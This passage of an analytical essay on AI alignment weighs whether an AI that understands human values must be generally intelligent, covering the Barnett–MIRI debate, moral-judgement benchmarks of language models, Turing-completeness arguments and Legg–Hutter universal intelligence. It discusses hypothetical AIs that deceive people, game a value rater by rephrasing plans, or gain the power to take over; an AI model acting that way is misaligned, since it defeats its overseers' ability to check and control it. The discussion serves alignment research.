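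Sotala still thinks that values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. His *Degrees of Freedom Thesis* is one hypothesis that would explain this. It holds that human values can be extended to new cases in many ways, so an AI might agree with us in every test and then extend them in a way that most of us would reject. One possible reason is that people know feelings such as loneliness from having felt them. Another is that people share needs that limit where their moral reasoning goes. For example, a machine that doesn't eat has no need that would stop it from concluding that a cow's life matters as much as a human's. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead expects that a system taught human values thoroughly, in real situations, while it grows to human-level intelligence will very likely act on them. Both theses are guesses about systems that did not exist at the time.

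### GPT-4 and the argument about what it showed

By 2023 anyone could describe the care home to GPT-4 and get a sensible answer about the sedatives. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thought that this should make Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, all researchers at MIRI, more optimistic. He agreed with them that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. But he pointed out that such an AI can also be useless as a judge of those values, because it might lie or stay silent. Developers need a function they can query, which takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is. MIRI's researchers had called the search for such a function the *value identification problem*. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to solving it, because it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person,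 in answers that everyone could read.

A commenter on the post restated this in terms of program length. In the commenter's version, programmers can't write human values into an AI if those values are complex, but they can write a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step in the old argument. He said that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences. The complexity of human values matters because the methods for doing that are unreliable, and so are more likely to miss a complicated target than a simple one. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are nice to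 have but don't address the main problem.

Bensinger observed that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. Nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem, so he asked what GPT-4 adds. One answer is that an AI could consult GPT-4 millions of times a day, which no person would tolerate. But if consulting GPT-4 is like phoning an ordinary person, as Bensinger's comparison grants, then GPT-4 understands human values about as well as an ordinary person does, which matters more for premise 1.

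Soares thought that the standard was wrong. He said the hard part is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Suppose the care home's AI considers a million plans, and a rater with ordinary human judgement scores them all correctly except for one terrible plan, which it scores highest. The mistake will almost never matter if the AI suggests a plan at random, but if the AI picks the plan with the highest score, it will always pick the terrible one. A rater that is good enough for everyday advice may therefore be far too unreliable to supply the goal of a powerful planner.

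Barnett asked Soares to name something in this area that humans could do but language models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with something like coherent extrapolated volition. He added that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially. It is also a very high bar, since hardly any humans have come up with such an idea.

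Much of the exchange was about who had claimed what. Barnett quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares called the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron, a fairly realistic picture of AI. Soares quoted the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he wrote that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting the essay and that its example was not about an AI. A reader replied that the genies in the essay were obviously stand-ins for AI, and quoted another essay from 2007 in which Yudkowsky wrote of "the genie of an imagined AI".

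The record seems to partly support both sides. MIRI's researchers did say for many years that a superintelligence would understand us, and Barnett never denied it. But one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 did before it could match humans in general science ability. This admission matters more here than who was misread. If understanding human values came only with the full range of human abilities, GPT-4's grasp of everyday morality should have come with the ability to do science as well as we can, but it didn't.

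Another reader, who had read the whole discussion, suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". In this reader's view, Barnett meant what you find out by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations (level 1), which GPT-4 or a passer-by can tell you. MIRI's researchers meant something like the output of coherent extrapolated volition (level 3). The reader thought that working this out would take new concepts and long moral deliberation, and would be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries, which was far beyond GPT-4. The reader was also not sure that the level 3 notion was coherent.

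Barnett agreed that idealised values matter for an AI that will run the world by itself. But he recalled that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AIs that carry out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, and that these AIs need to understand much less about human values. Making the residents of one care home happier is also a limited task, which needs level 1 and a good deal of level 2, but not a theory of what humanity would want after centuries of reflection.

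Somebody in the thread told Bensinger that "software that understands language and does ~nothing else" must make it easier to get computers to do what we mean. For example, developers could make an AI think in text that people can read. Bensinger called this useful but not a major part of the solution. "Nothing else" was already an exaggeration in 2023, since GPT-4 could write programs and pass exams. Still, it could not have taken over the world, even though it could explain why sedating the residents was a bad idea.

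### Tests of moral judgement

Barnett relied largely on his own experience of talking to GPT-4. Researchers have since measured the moral judgement of language models more carefully, but there is disagreement about whether to call what they measure "moral competence". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current models have moral competence if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Understanding human values, as defined here, requires none of these, so a model could lack all of them and still reach any of the three levels.

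*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with members of the public on twelve short moral scenarios from earlier research. Models and people listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and said what further information would help. The researchers chose the best of four to six human answers for each scenario, and 590 other people then compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The margins were small. GPT-4o's largest advantage was in spotting relevant features, where the estimates imply that a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

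Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios have a serious flaw as a test, because whoever writes a short moral scenario has already left out nearly everything that doesn't matter. In the care home scenario, the AI reads that a widow with dementia believes her husband is alive. In real life, that fact might be one line in forty pages of notes about laundry and medication. The team therefore wrote twelve new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and this time several of the models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. All six models are now old, and their successors may well do better, but the reversal suggests that tests with ready-made scenarios, including casual conversations like Barnett's, make models look better than they are.

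*MoReBench* (2025) is a larger test that concentrates on reasoning. For its 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma. A criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular person the decision affects. Another language model then checked which criteria each system's written reasoning met, though for some commercial systems only a summary of that reasoning was available. On average the systems met roughly 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against each other. The best model on weighing, a version of Qwen3, met 65%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27%. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the risk that pupils who rely on the tutor too much will stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. In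 one about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

These numbers are better than they look. Experts also wrote careful answers to 30 of the dilemmas, with one group defending one conclusion and a second group the opposite one. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the benchmark's weighted score, where a perfect answer gets 1. So a good answer by a trained philosopher also misses a lot of what other philosophers consider essential. The weighted score isn't directly comparable with the percentages above, but the experts' results make it hard to argue that a model that meets half of the criteria reasons worse than an expert. The mistakes about chess and patients are more worrying, because they are failures to notice ordinary consequences, and noticing those is most of what level 2 requires.

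In the most recent test, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) looked at what nine leading models do when put in charge of three simulated jobs. In one job, a customer-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of her budget. They wrote five versions of the scenario that differed only in wording, set five prices ranging from a trivial fee to half of a monthly pension, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They did not assume that either decision was right. They reasoned that a model with any consistent view should decide the same way whatever the wording, and that it may switch its decision once as the price rises but should not go back and forth.

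No model met the researchers' standards of consistency in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Rewording alone, with the same facts and stakes, changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three scenarios. The 99-point shift is the largest, not a typical one, and the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible. A model that answers those inconsistently may be consistent where nearly everyone agrees. The study also has no human comparison group, and people's answers depend on wording too. Most importantly, it measures actions, and a model might correctly predict what the customer's family would think of the sale and recommend it anyway.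 But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model as a value function, because a planner could get a plan approved by rephrasing it instead of finding a better one. This is a version of the problem that Soares described.

### What each level requires

Current systems reach level 1 when someone describes the situation clearly. Their verdicts on ordinary cases are about as good as an ordinary person's, though they change too easily when the description is reworded. The systems that do best at this level today have many other abilities, but it does not require general intelligence. Delphi, a research system from 2021, gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations and could do little else. Kilov and colleagues say that it modelled common moral intuitions effectively, although they deny that it could reason about ethics. Level 1 involves only predicting those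 intuitions, so Delphi could do it respectably despite its narrow abilities.

At level 2, language models can often raise considerations that the person asking has missed, but they also overlook patients in a question about patient care. Premise 1 is more plausible here, because judging an unfamiliar plan means foreseeing its consequences, which takes knowledge of how people and institutions behave. The amount of knowledge needed depends on the range of plans. An experienced nurse might judge the talking device very well but be unable to assess a plan to redesign the banking system, and an AI could likewise be a good judge of care homes and little else. To judge any plan well, an AI would need competence across many domains, which is general intelligence in the looser sense. It would not need to carry out the plans itself, and other people could supply some of the technical facts, as with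 the programmer's client.

No system has shown that it can work out idealised values, and it is hard to see how one could, since nobody knows the right answers. *MoReBench* also tested how well models reason strictly within a given moral theory, and they did better with Kantian and utilitarian ethics, at about 65% of the possible score, than with virtue ethics, at 58%. A machine with this bias might skew its account of what humanity would value on reflection towards the theories it handles best. If idealised values exist at all, working them out probably does take general intelligence, and more of it than any human has. That would make Premise 1 true, but it would also imply that no human understands human values.

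Developers who want a harmless adviser don't need level 3. They need to know whether people would object to a plan and what effects it might have that nobody has considered. When the answer depends on what people would think after long reflection, the adviser can say so and recommend a plan that leaves them free to change their minds. For example, the care home could try the device for a month with a few residents whose families agree, and keep the evening staff.

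## Turing-completeness and the idea that general intelligence is all or nothing

An adviser that judges plans for a care home will stay harmless only if the abilities it needs don't come with all the others. Premise 2 implies they might, because it treats general intelligence as one ability that covers every cognitive task. Several writers defend this idea by comparing minds with computers. A computer either can run every program or it can't, and these writers think general intelligence is similarly all or nothing.

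### What a universal machine can do

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that can do any calculation a clerk could do by following fixed rules. A *Turing machine* has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts with its head at the right-hand end. If the head reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

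That machine can only add one. Turing showed how to build a single machine that does the work of all the others. Its user writes the rule table of some other machine *M* on the tape, followed by an input *x*. The *universal machine* U then looks up *M*'s rules and carries them out one at a time, so that

U(*M*, *x*) = *M*(*x*)

for every *M* and every *x*. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can do the same, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run.

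A machine that falls short of this can fail at simple tasks. Suppose a machine with 1,000 internal states and nothing to write on has to check that every opening bracket in a line has a closing one. It needs to remember how many brackets are open. There are 1,001 possible counts from 0 to 1,000, so at least two of them, say 400 and 700, must leave the machine in the same state. If it correctly accepts 400 opening brackets followed by 400 closing ones, it will also wrongly accept 700 followed by 400. A machine with more states will still fail on long enough lines, but one with an unlimited tape can count to any number. No real computer has unlimited memory, so none is Turing-complete in the strictest sense, but people apply the term to laptops because their owners can always add more memory.

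Even a very simple system can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. It has only eight rules, yet a long enough row can run any program. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (Liron Shapira, 2023) quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who finds it difficult to write a useful system that isn't Turing-complete. One of Branwen's examples is CSS, the language web designers use to set fonts and colours.

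Also, no ordinary computer can compute more than a Turing-complete one can. Mathematicians have proposed many general definitions of step-by-step calculation that look nothing like Turing's, and they all allow the same calculations. This is the main evidence for the *Church–Turing thesis*, which is that a Turing machine can do anything that a definite procedure can do. A supercomputer is faster than a laptop, and a quantum computer is much faster still on some problems, but a laptop with enough memory could eventually compute anything that either of them can. Mathematicians can define machines that compute more, for instance by solving the halting problem, but building one would apparently require different laws of physics.

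### From computers to minds

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch applies this result to the brain. He argues that all thinking is computation and that the brain, like any universal computer, can emulate every other computer. He concludes that humans can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can remove any difference in those. Deutsch calls people *universal explainers*, meaning they can understand anything anyone can explain.

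In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch responds to the objection that some thoughts need a special kind of brain. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain responsible for love or for mathematical insight. That part, he argues, affects the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of certain chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job.

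Deutsch thinks a mind needs more than universal hardware. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. The ape lacks the program, which for Deutsch is the ability to create new explanations by guessing and criticising the guesses. He regards this ability as all or nothing. Patel suggested that a cat has a limited version of it, because a cat may work out that it can open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen anyone do so. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, much as a wolf does when it chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen before. He said that telling a story about the wolf takes less sophisticated programming, but no wolf can do it.

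A chess engine gets better as programmers confine its attention more narrowly to promising moves. Deutsch thinks a general intelligence can't work like that, because it has to be free to consider any idea, including giving up chess. If he's right, nobody could prove from its initial state that it would never think of some particular plan, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a harmless general intelligence. He isn't very worried by this, since the same is true of children, and he expects AGIs brought up in an open society to be mostly decent.

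Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, starts from a similar idea but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. He observes that people constantly build new concepts out of old ones. We group a long series of chess moves into a strategy, or a crowd of traders into a market, and then reason about the whole without tracking its parts. The only limit he sees to this process is working memory, which we can extend with pen and paper. He also thinks that any capable agent needs this process, because the world is far larger than its mind and it can't know in advance what sort of thing it will have to think about. He concludes that there is only one way to be generally capable, and that a system either has the mechanism for building concepts this way or lacks it.

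If Ruthenis is right, developers can't choose which skills a general intelligence has. They couldn't build "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer", any more than they could build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. To invent a new field of mathematics, a system has to grasp concepts unlike any it has met and use them to reach a goal. According to Ruthenis, a system that can do this also has the basic machinery for inventing ways to deceive people. If its developers removed the tricks it already knew, it could devise others.

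The comparison with cars makes the argument look stronger than it is. Someone who can drive a red car can already drive a blue one, but an engineer who wants to become a con artist has to learn a lot about people. One commenter on the post pointed out that mathematicians score higher than average on tests of autistic traits, and that classic tests for autism measure how well people infer the false beliefs of others. Another commenter, who had a high score on one of these tests and had done well in mathematics competitions, replied that such people may dislike lying but can work out a consistent lie if they have to. Ruthenis thought that autistic people can reason about deception as well as anyone, but can't easily turn that reasoning into social skill because people have little power to rewrite their own instincts. He expects a superintelligence to have much more of this power.

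That may be true of a superintelligence, but according to the reply itself, a mind can have the general mechanism and still be far better at engineering than at scheming. Ruthenis makes a similar concession in a footnote. He imagines a general AI that can create any mental skill, and a second one that watches it and deletes the skill of programming perfectly in Python whenever it appears. The combined system could never program perfectly in Python, even though both AIs have the complete mechanism. Ruthenis regards only the capacity to acquire skills as inseparable, and a system can have that capacity without having the skills.

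### Whether there is a threshold left to cross

A commenter called cfoster0 accepted that Turing-completeness is a sharp threshold, but asked where the matching threshold for minds was. It could be in a mind's architecture, its algorithm or what it has learned. The architectural threshold requires only a control system combined with a memory, so computers crossed it decades ago and many animals probably did long before. General algorithms are also old. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment and gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Practical approximations to AIXI have not brought a great leap in performance. Humans did pull far ahead of other animals in what they have learned, but cfoster0 thought this happened gradually, as language and culture allowed them to accumulate knowledge.

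Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any new concept the mind constructs, so it needs Turing-completeness to get started but isn't the same thing. Suppose you have forgotten noughts and crosses, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game in your head, and you would win easily. An animal that comes across a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it. Ruthenis thinks the animal learns what the fruit is and what to do about it at the same time, whereas a person can form the concept first and then work out how to use it.

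As cfoster0 replied, nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal that has no language, so the animal's failure doesn't show that it lacks a special planning algorithm. Similarly, a pocket calculator and the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game can't learn physics because they have very little memory or no learning algorithm, so we don't need to explain their failure by saying that they also lack a further property called general intelligence. Ruthenis responded that language and culture themselves depend on that property, and that he and cfoster0 were therefore giving the same explanation. The discussion ended after Ruthenis said that they might need mathematical frameworks and experiments to get further.

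cfoster0's explanation is simpler and relies only on known differences. It doesn't explain why only humans went on to accumulate so much culture, which might have required some small initial advantage. But a small advantage that took thousands of generations to have a large effect is rather different from a sudden change that makes a harmless machine dangerous.

Another commenter suggested a mathematical model that contains a threshold but also gives some warning of it. One way to interpret the model is to suppose that each useful idea leads on average to *r* more ideas. An initial stock of *a* ideas then leads to a total of

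*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a* / (1 − *r*).

The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8 and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. So 0.99 and 1 differ in kind, but anyone counting the ideas would see the total climb steeply well before *r* reaches 1. The commenter also found it strange to give GPT-4 a general intelligence of zero, as an all-or-nothing view might require.

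Ruthenis allows that there may be a period in which an AI is generally intelligent but too weak to take over. When the AI first acquires the general mechanism, the mechanism might have little computing power, the AI might seldom use it, and learned habits might often override it. Humans likewise hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached their modern size.

He doubts that developers could use this period. Habits would still produce nearly all of a weak general intelligence's behaviour, so developers who experimented on it would mostly find ways of controlling habits. These would fail once the general mechanism became dominant. The period might also be very short. If an AI already has far more computing power and training than a general intelligence needs, the mechanism might become stronger than the human version within a few steps of first appearing. Developers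 might not even notice it, because from the outside a weak general intelligence looks much like an AI with a very large number of habits.

Ruthenis uses an example to show how hard it is to tell the difference. Someone tells a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model correctly answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model has something like a form with blanks for a variable's name and value, and just fills them in. He believed that language models did everything this way, using a vast hierarchy of ready-made procedures, and that only training could add new ones. He put the chance that GPT-4 could devise its own procedures at under 2%. Another commenter expected good tests to show that GPT-4 had a modest ability to do so and that later models would improve gradually.

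Part of Ruthenis's evidence was that the models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs. That described the models of early 2023 reasonably well, but it describes today's much less well. This matters because he wrote that an AI research assistant would either be unable to contribute novel results or be a threat to human existence. An AI that made real discoveries and still couldn't take over would be a counterexample. He could classify it as a weak general intelligence, but then a useful and fairly harmless kind of AI would exist.

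### Any goal as an input

Shapira defends a different comparison with Turing-completeness. He calls an AI *goal-complete* if it can take any goal as input and act effectively to steer the future towards it. He expects AI to converge on this design for the same reason that electronics converged on general-purpose chips. The 1976 game *Breakout* ran on circuits that Atari had designed for that game alone. Today even microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes contain general-purpose chips, which run programs for tasks as simple as counting down the seconds. Shapira compares people who dismiss the dangers of AI because of what language models can't do to someone who looked at *Breakout* and concluded that no game would ever need a general-purpose chip.

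A toothbrush's chip could run a guidance program for a flight to the Moon, but its manufacturer has installed a program that only runs the toothbrush. An adviser on human values might likewise run on hardware that could run any program, while its own program only assessed plans. Shapira could reply that in his analogy the AI corresponds to the chip and the goal to the program, so anyone able to change the goal of a goal-complete adviser could set it to work on taking over the world. That is a good reason to be careful with goal-complete AI, but it isn't a reason to think that every AI that understands human values must be goal-complete.

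A computer engineer who commented on the post thought Shapira had overlooked why general-purpose chips won. Their components are so cheap and reliable that it does no harm to use a more complicated chip than the job requires. AI is much less reliable, so the engineer expected manufacturers to prefer simple systems and surround them with safeguards. The engineer had once examined a water heater whose designer didn't trust the chip to turn off the heating element and had added a thermal fuse. Shapira saw no reason goal-complete AI should be unreliable, and expected people to use it because it would perform better than narrow AI. Even if Shapira is right about what manufacturers will want to build, narrower designs would remain possible.

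A commenter called Razied made a more basic objection, that no system can be good at achieving arbitrary goals. According to the *no free lunch* theorems in optimisation, all search methods do equally well when we average their results over every possible goal. For example, if three closed boxes may each contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. When all eight are equally likely, the first box you open has a prize in four of them, whichever box you choose. Opening it doesn't help you predict what is in the other two, so intelligence can't improve your chances. A third commenter answered that our world isn't random, and that people manage to pursue a great variety of goals. This is a good answer, but it means that a mind is effective because its assumptions suit our world, and Turing-completeness doesn't supply those assumptions.

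Shapira also had to say how well an AI must perform to count as goal-complete. One commenter asked whether a machine that tries random actions until it achieves its goal would qualify, since it would eventually succeed with any goal. Shapira agreed that steering the future that slowly or weakly is a degenerate case, but argued that the concept was still useful because humans and future AI form one clear group while other animals and narrow AI form another. When someone asked what made humans goal-complete, he said that many people in the smartest quarter can make plans that do much better than chance for a very broad range of goals. Both parts of that standard are matters of degree, so goal-completeness seems to be one too, whereas a universal machine runs *every* program correctly.

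### Running a program and finding one

Turing's result guarantees that a universal machine can do anything a computer can do, given the right program. It doesn't guarantee that the machine can find that program, learn what the program should do from limited data, or run it fast enough to be useful.

The programmer's client from the discussion of AI-completeness wanted a program 1,000 bits long. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, strings of that length. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. Deutsch's own work illustrates the gap between knowing that a program exists and having it. In a 2012 essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he argued that the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible, but that researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades.

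A universal machine also needs data to work out which concept or program is the right one. It could represent every concept that fitted the photographs in Yudkowsky's tank story, but this wouldn't help it choose between them. One of the programs it could run would correctly predict how the widow with the talking device will feel in a year, but the machine would still have to learn which one.

Running a program is also different from understanding what it does, which is a problem for Deutsch. In a discussion entitled *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a commenter pointed out that he could have learned enough arithmetic and symbol manipulation at kindergarten to perform any computational operation, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. A patient child with enough paper could carry out every step of a brilliant strategist's program without realising it was about war. So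 the fact that human brains can emulate any thinker doesn't prove that humans can understand whatever that thinker understands. To show that, Deutsch needs his separate theory of creativity, which the theory of computation doesn't prove.

Even the right program may take too long. Suppose a universal machine emulates a human mind but runs it a million times more slowly. An hour of thought then takes about 114 years, and a two-second pause before answering a question lasts 23 days. The machine could in principle produce everything a gifted manipulator would say, but too slowly to manipulate anyone in conversation.

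The choice of program can make a far bigger difference than this. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> routes. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A method from 1962 avoids most of this work by storing the best way of visiting each smaller group of cities, and takes about 10<sup>12</sup> steps. The same computer could finish these in roughly a quarter of an hour, although it is equally universal whichever program it runs.

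Patel raised the human version of this problem. In a survey of American adults, more than a fifth couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except where people have serious brain defects, the obstacle is in their software, meaning their knowledge, culture and interests. He gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Perhaps nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from speaking Mandarin, but he still couldn't work as an interpreter tomorrow.

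Speed can also work against us. A machine that ran a human-like mind a million times faster would fit 114 years of thought into an hour. It would belong to the same class as we do, because we could eventually compute anything it could, but it would have an enormous lead. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Perhaps they eventually could, but they might not be able to when the machine is first switched on. So even if humans are universal, that gives us little protection from a superintelligence and little reason to think that an AI which understands us is one.

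### What remains of premise 2

If universality holds only in principle, premise 2 has to change to something like "a general intelligence with enough time, memory and opportunity to learn could eventually do any cognitive task". This much weaker premise doesn't imply that an AI that understands people well can already program, persuade or plan well enough to satisfy premise 4. The conclusion would also have to change, from "can take over" to "could become able to take over if it had the resources and learned the right things".

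One commenter asked Ruthenis why an AGI would be able to take over the world when humans, who also have general intelligence, can't. He answered that human minds are short of computing power and can't freely rewrite themselves, and that there is no reason an AI would stop at the same limits. This is a sensible reason to worry, but it depends on how much computing power the AI has and how freely it can rewrite itself, and both are matters of degree.

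The weaker premise leaves room for a harmless period. Deutsch, like Ruthenis, thinks our ancestors had the capacity for general thought long before they achieved much with it. In his account, they spent hundreds of thousands of years in near stasis because their cultures suppressed new ideas. AI developers would be trying to encourage new ideas, so we shouldn't expect a harmless period for AI to last nearly as long.

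A permanently harmless design is harder to reconcile with even the weaker premise. If the adviser is generally intelligent, its developers can't assume it is unable to think of a takeover. They have to limit what it learns, how much computing power it gets and what it can affect. Some of these limits should work like the water heater's fuse, which cuts off the heat whatever the chip does. If the adviser isn't generally intelligent, premise 2 doesn't apply to it. Delphi could predict everyday moral judgements without any sign of the mechanism Ruthenis describes. An adviser on entirely new technologies might need that mechanism, unless it left the hardest cases to people.

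## Mathematical definitions of universal intelligence and their limits

Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could eventually compute, whereas premise 2 requires an ability to do things well. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define such an ability mathematically. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this summary into a formula that gives any agent a single score.

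### One number for every agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Nearly any task fits this format, including chess and giving advice.

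The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- *E* contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
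- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *μ*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who write intelligence tests rely on the same principle when they expect 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives these four numbers, followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*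 (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The four numbers fit 2*k* and the longer formula equally well, so a preference for 10 has to come from an assumption about what the world is usually like.

The weights can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (real environments would have much higher complexities). In the first, the agent chooses between two switches, one of which always gives a reward. The second is a maze. In the third, the agent reads plans for a care home and earns rewards by predicting which ones the residents would object to.

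| Agent | Switches | Maze | Care home | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5625 | 0.3 |
| Adviser | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1875 | 0.4875 |

With the original weights, the generalist scores ½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6 + ⅛ × 0.1 = 0.5625, three times the adviser's score. If we reverse the weights, the adviser scores higher, although neither agent has changed. The generalist's original lead depended on weighting the switches four times as heavily as the care home.

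Legg and Hutter want specialized systems to score badly. They rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which action has been most rewarding after each observation and acts at random one time in ten. Deep Blue plays far better chess, but it can't exploit even trivial patterns in anything else.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter had invented earlier, is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It starts by giving every environment in *E* a probability proportional to its weight. On each turn, it raises the probability of environments consistent with what it has just seen and lowers the probability of the rest. For each available action, it then works out everything that could follow, including its own later actions, and calculates the expected total reward, averaged over all the environments that are still possible. It takes the action with the highest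 expected total.

This procedure can go badly wrong in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note if they say yes and loses it if they say no. After twelve rounds any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note.

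Suppose this rule takes 10 more bits to describe than the rule that yes always pays. The shooting rule then starts with 1/1,024 of the simpler rule's probability. The first twelve rounds don't change the ratio, because both rules predict the same results. If these are the only two rules that matter, AIXI says yes and gets shot. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, and say that a dim player who said no would survive by "dumb luck". Their definition ranks agents by average performance, so the most intelligent agent may not do best in the environment it is actually in.

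Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment, and considering every possible future would take an impossible amount of computing power anyway. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating scores by testing agents in randomly generated environments, but acknowledged that they had a definition but not yet a practical test.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an alternative that makes the environments more complex as the subject succeeds. Its result is a measure of how much complexity and speed the subject can cope with, rather than an average over all environments. When researchers tried a prototype on humans and some standard learning programs, the humans did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly. They list several possible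 reasons, including that the patterns were too simple and that the test involved no social behaviour.

They may be right about the prototype, but Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs on the full definition, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from our own senses. If humans scored modestly, our ability to program computers or persuade one another would not come from universal intelligence.

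### No free lunch

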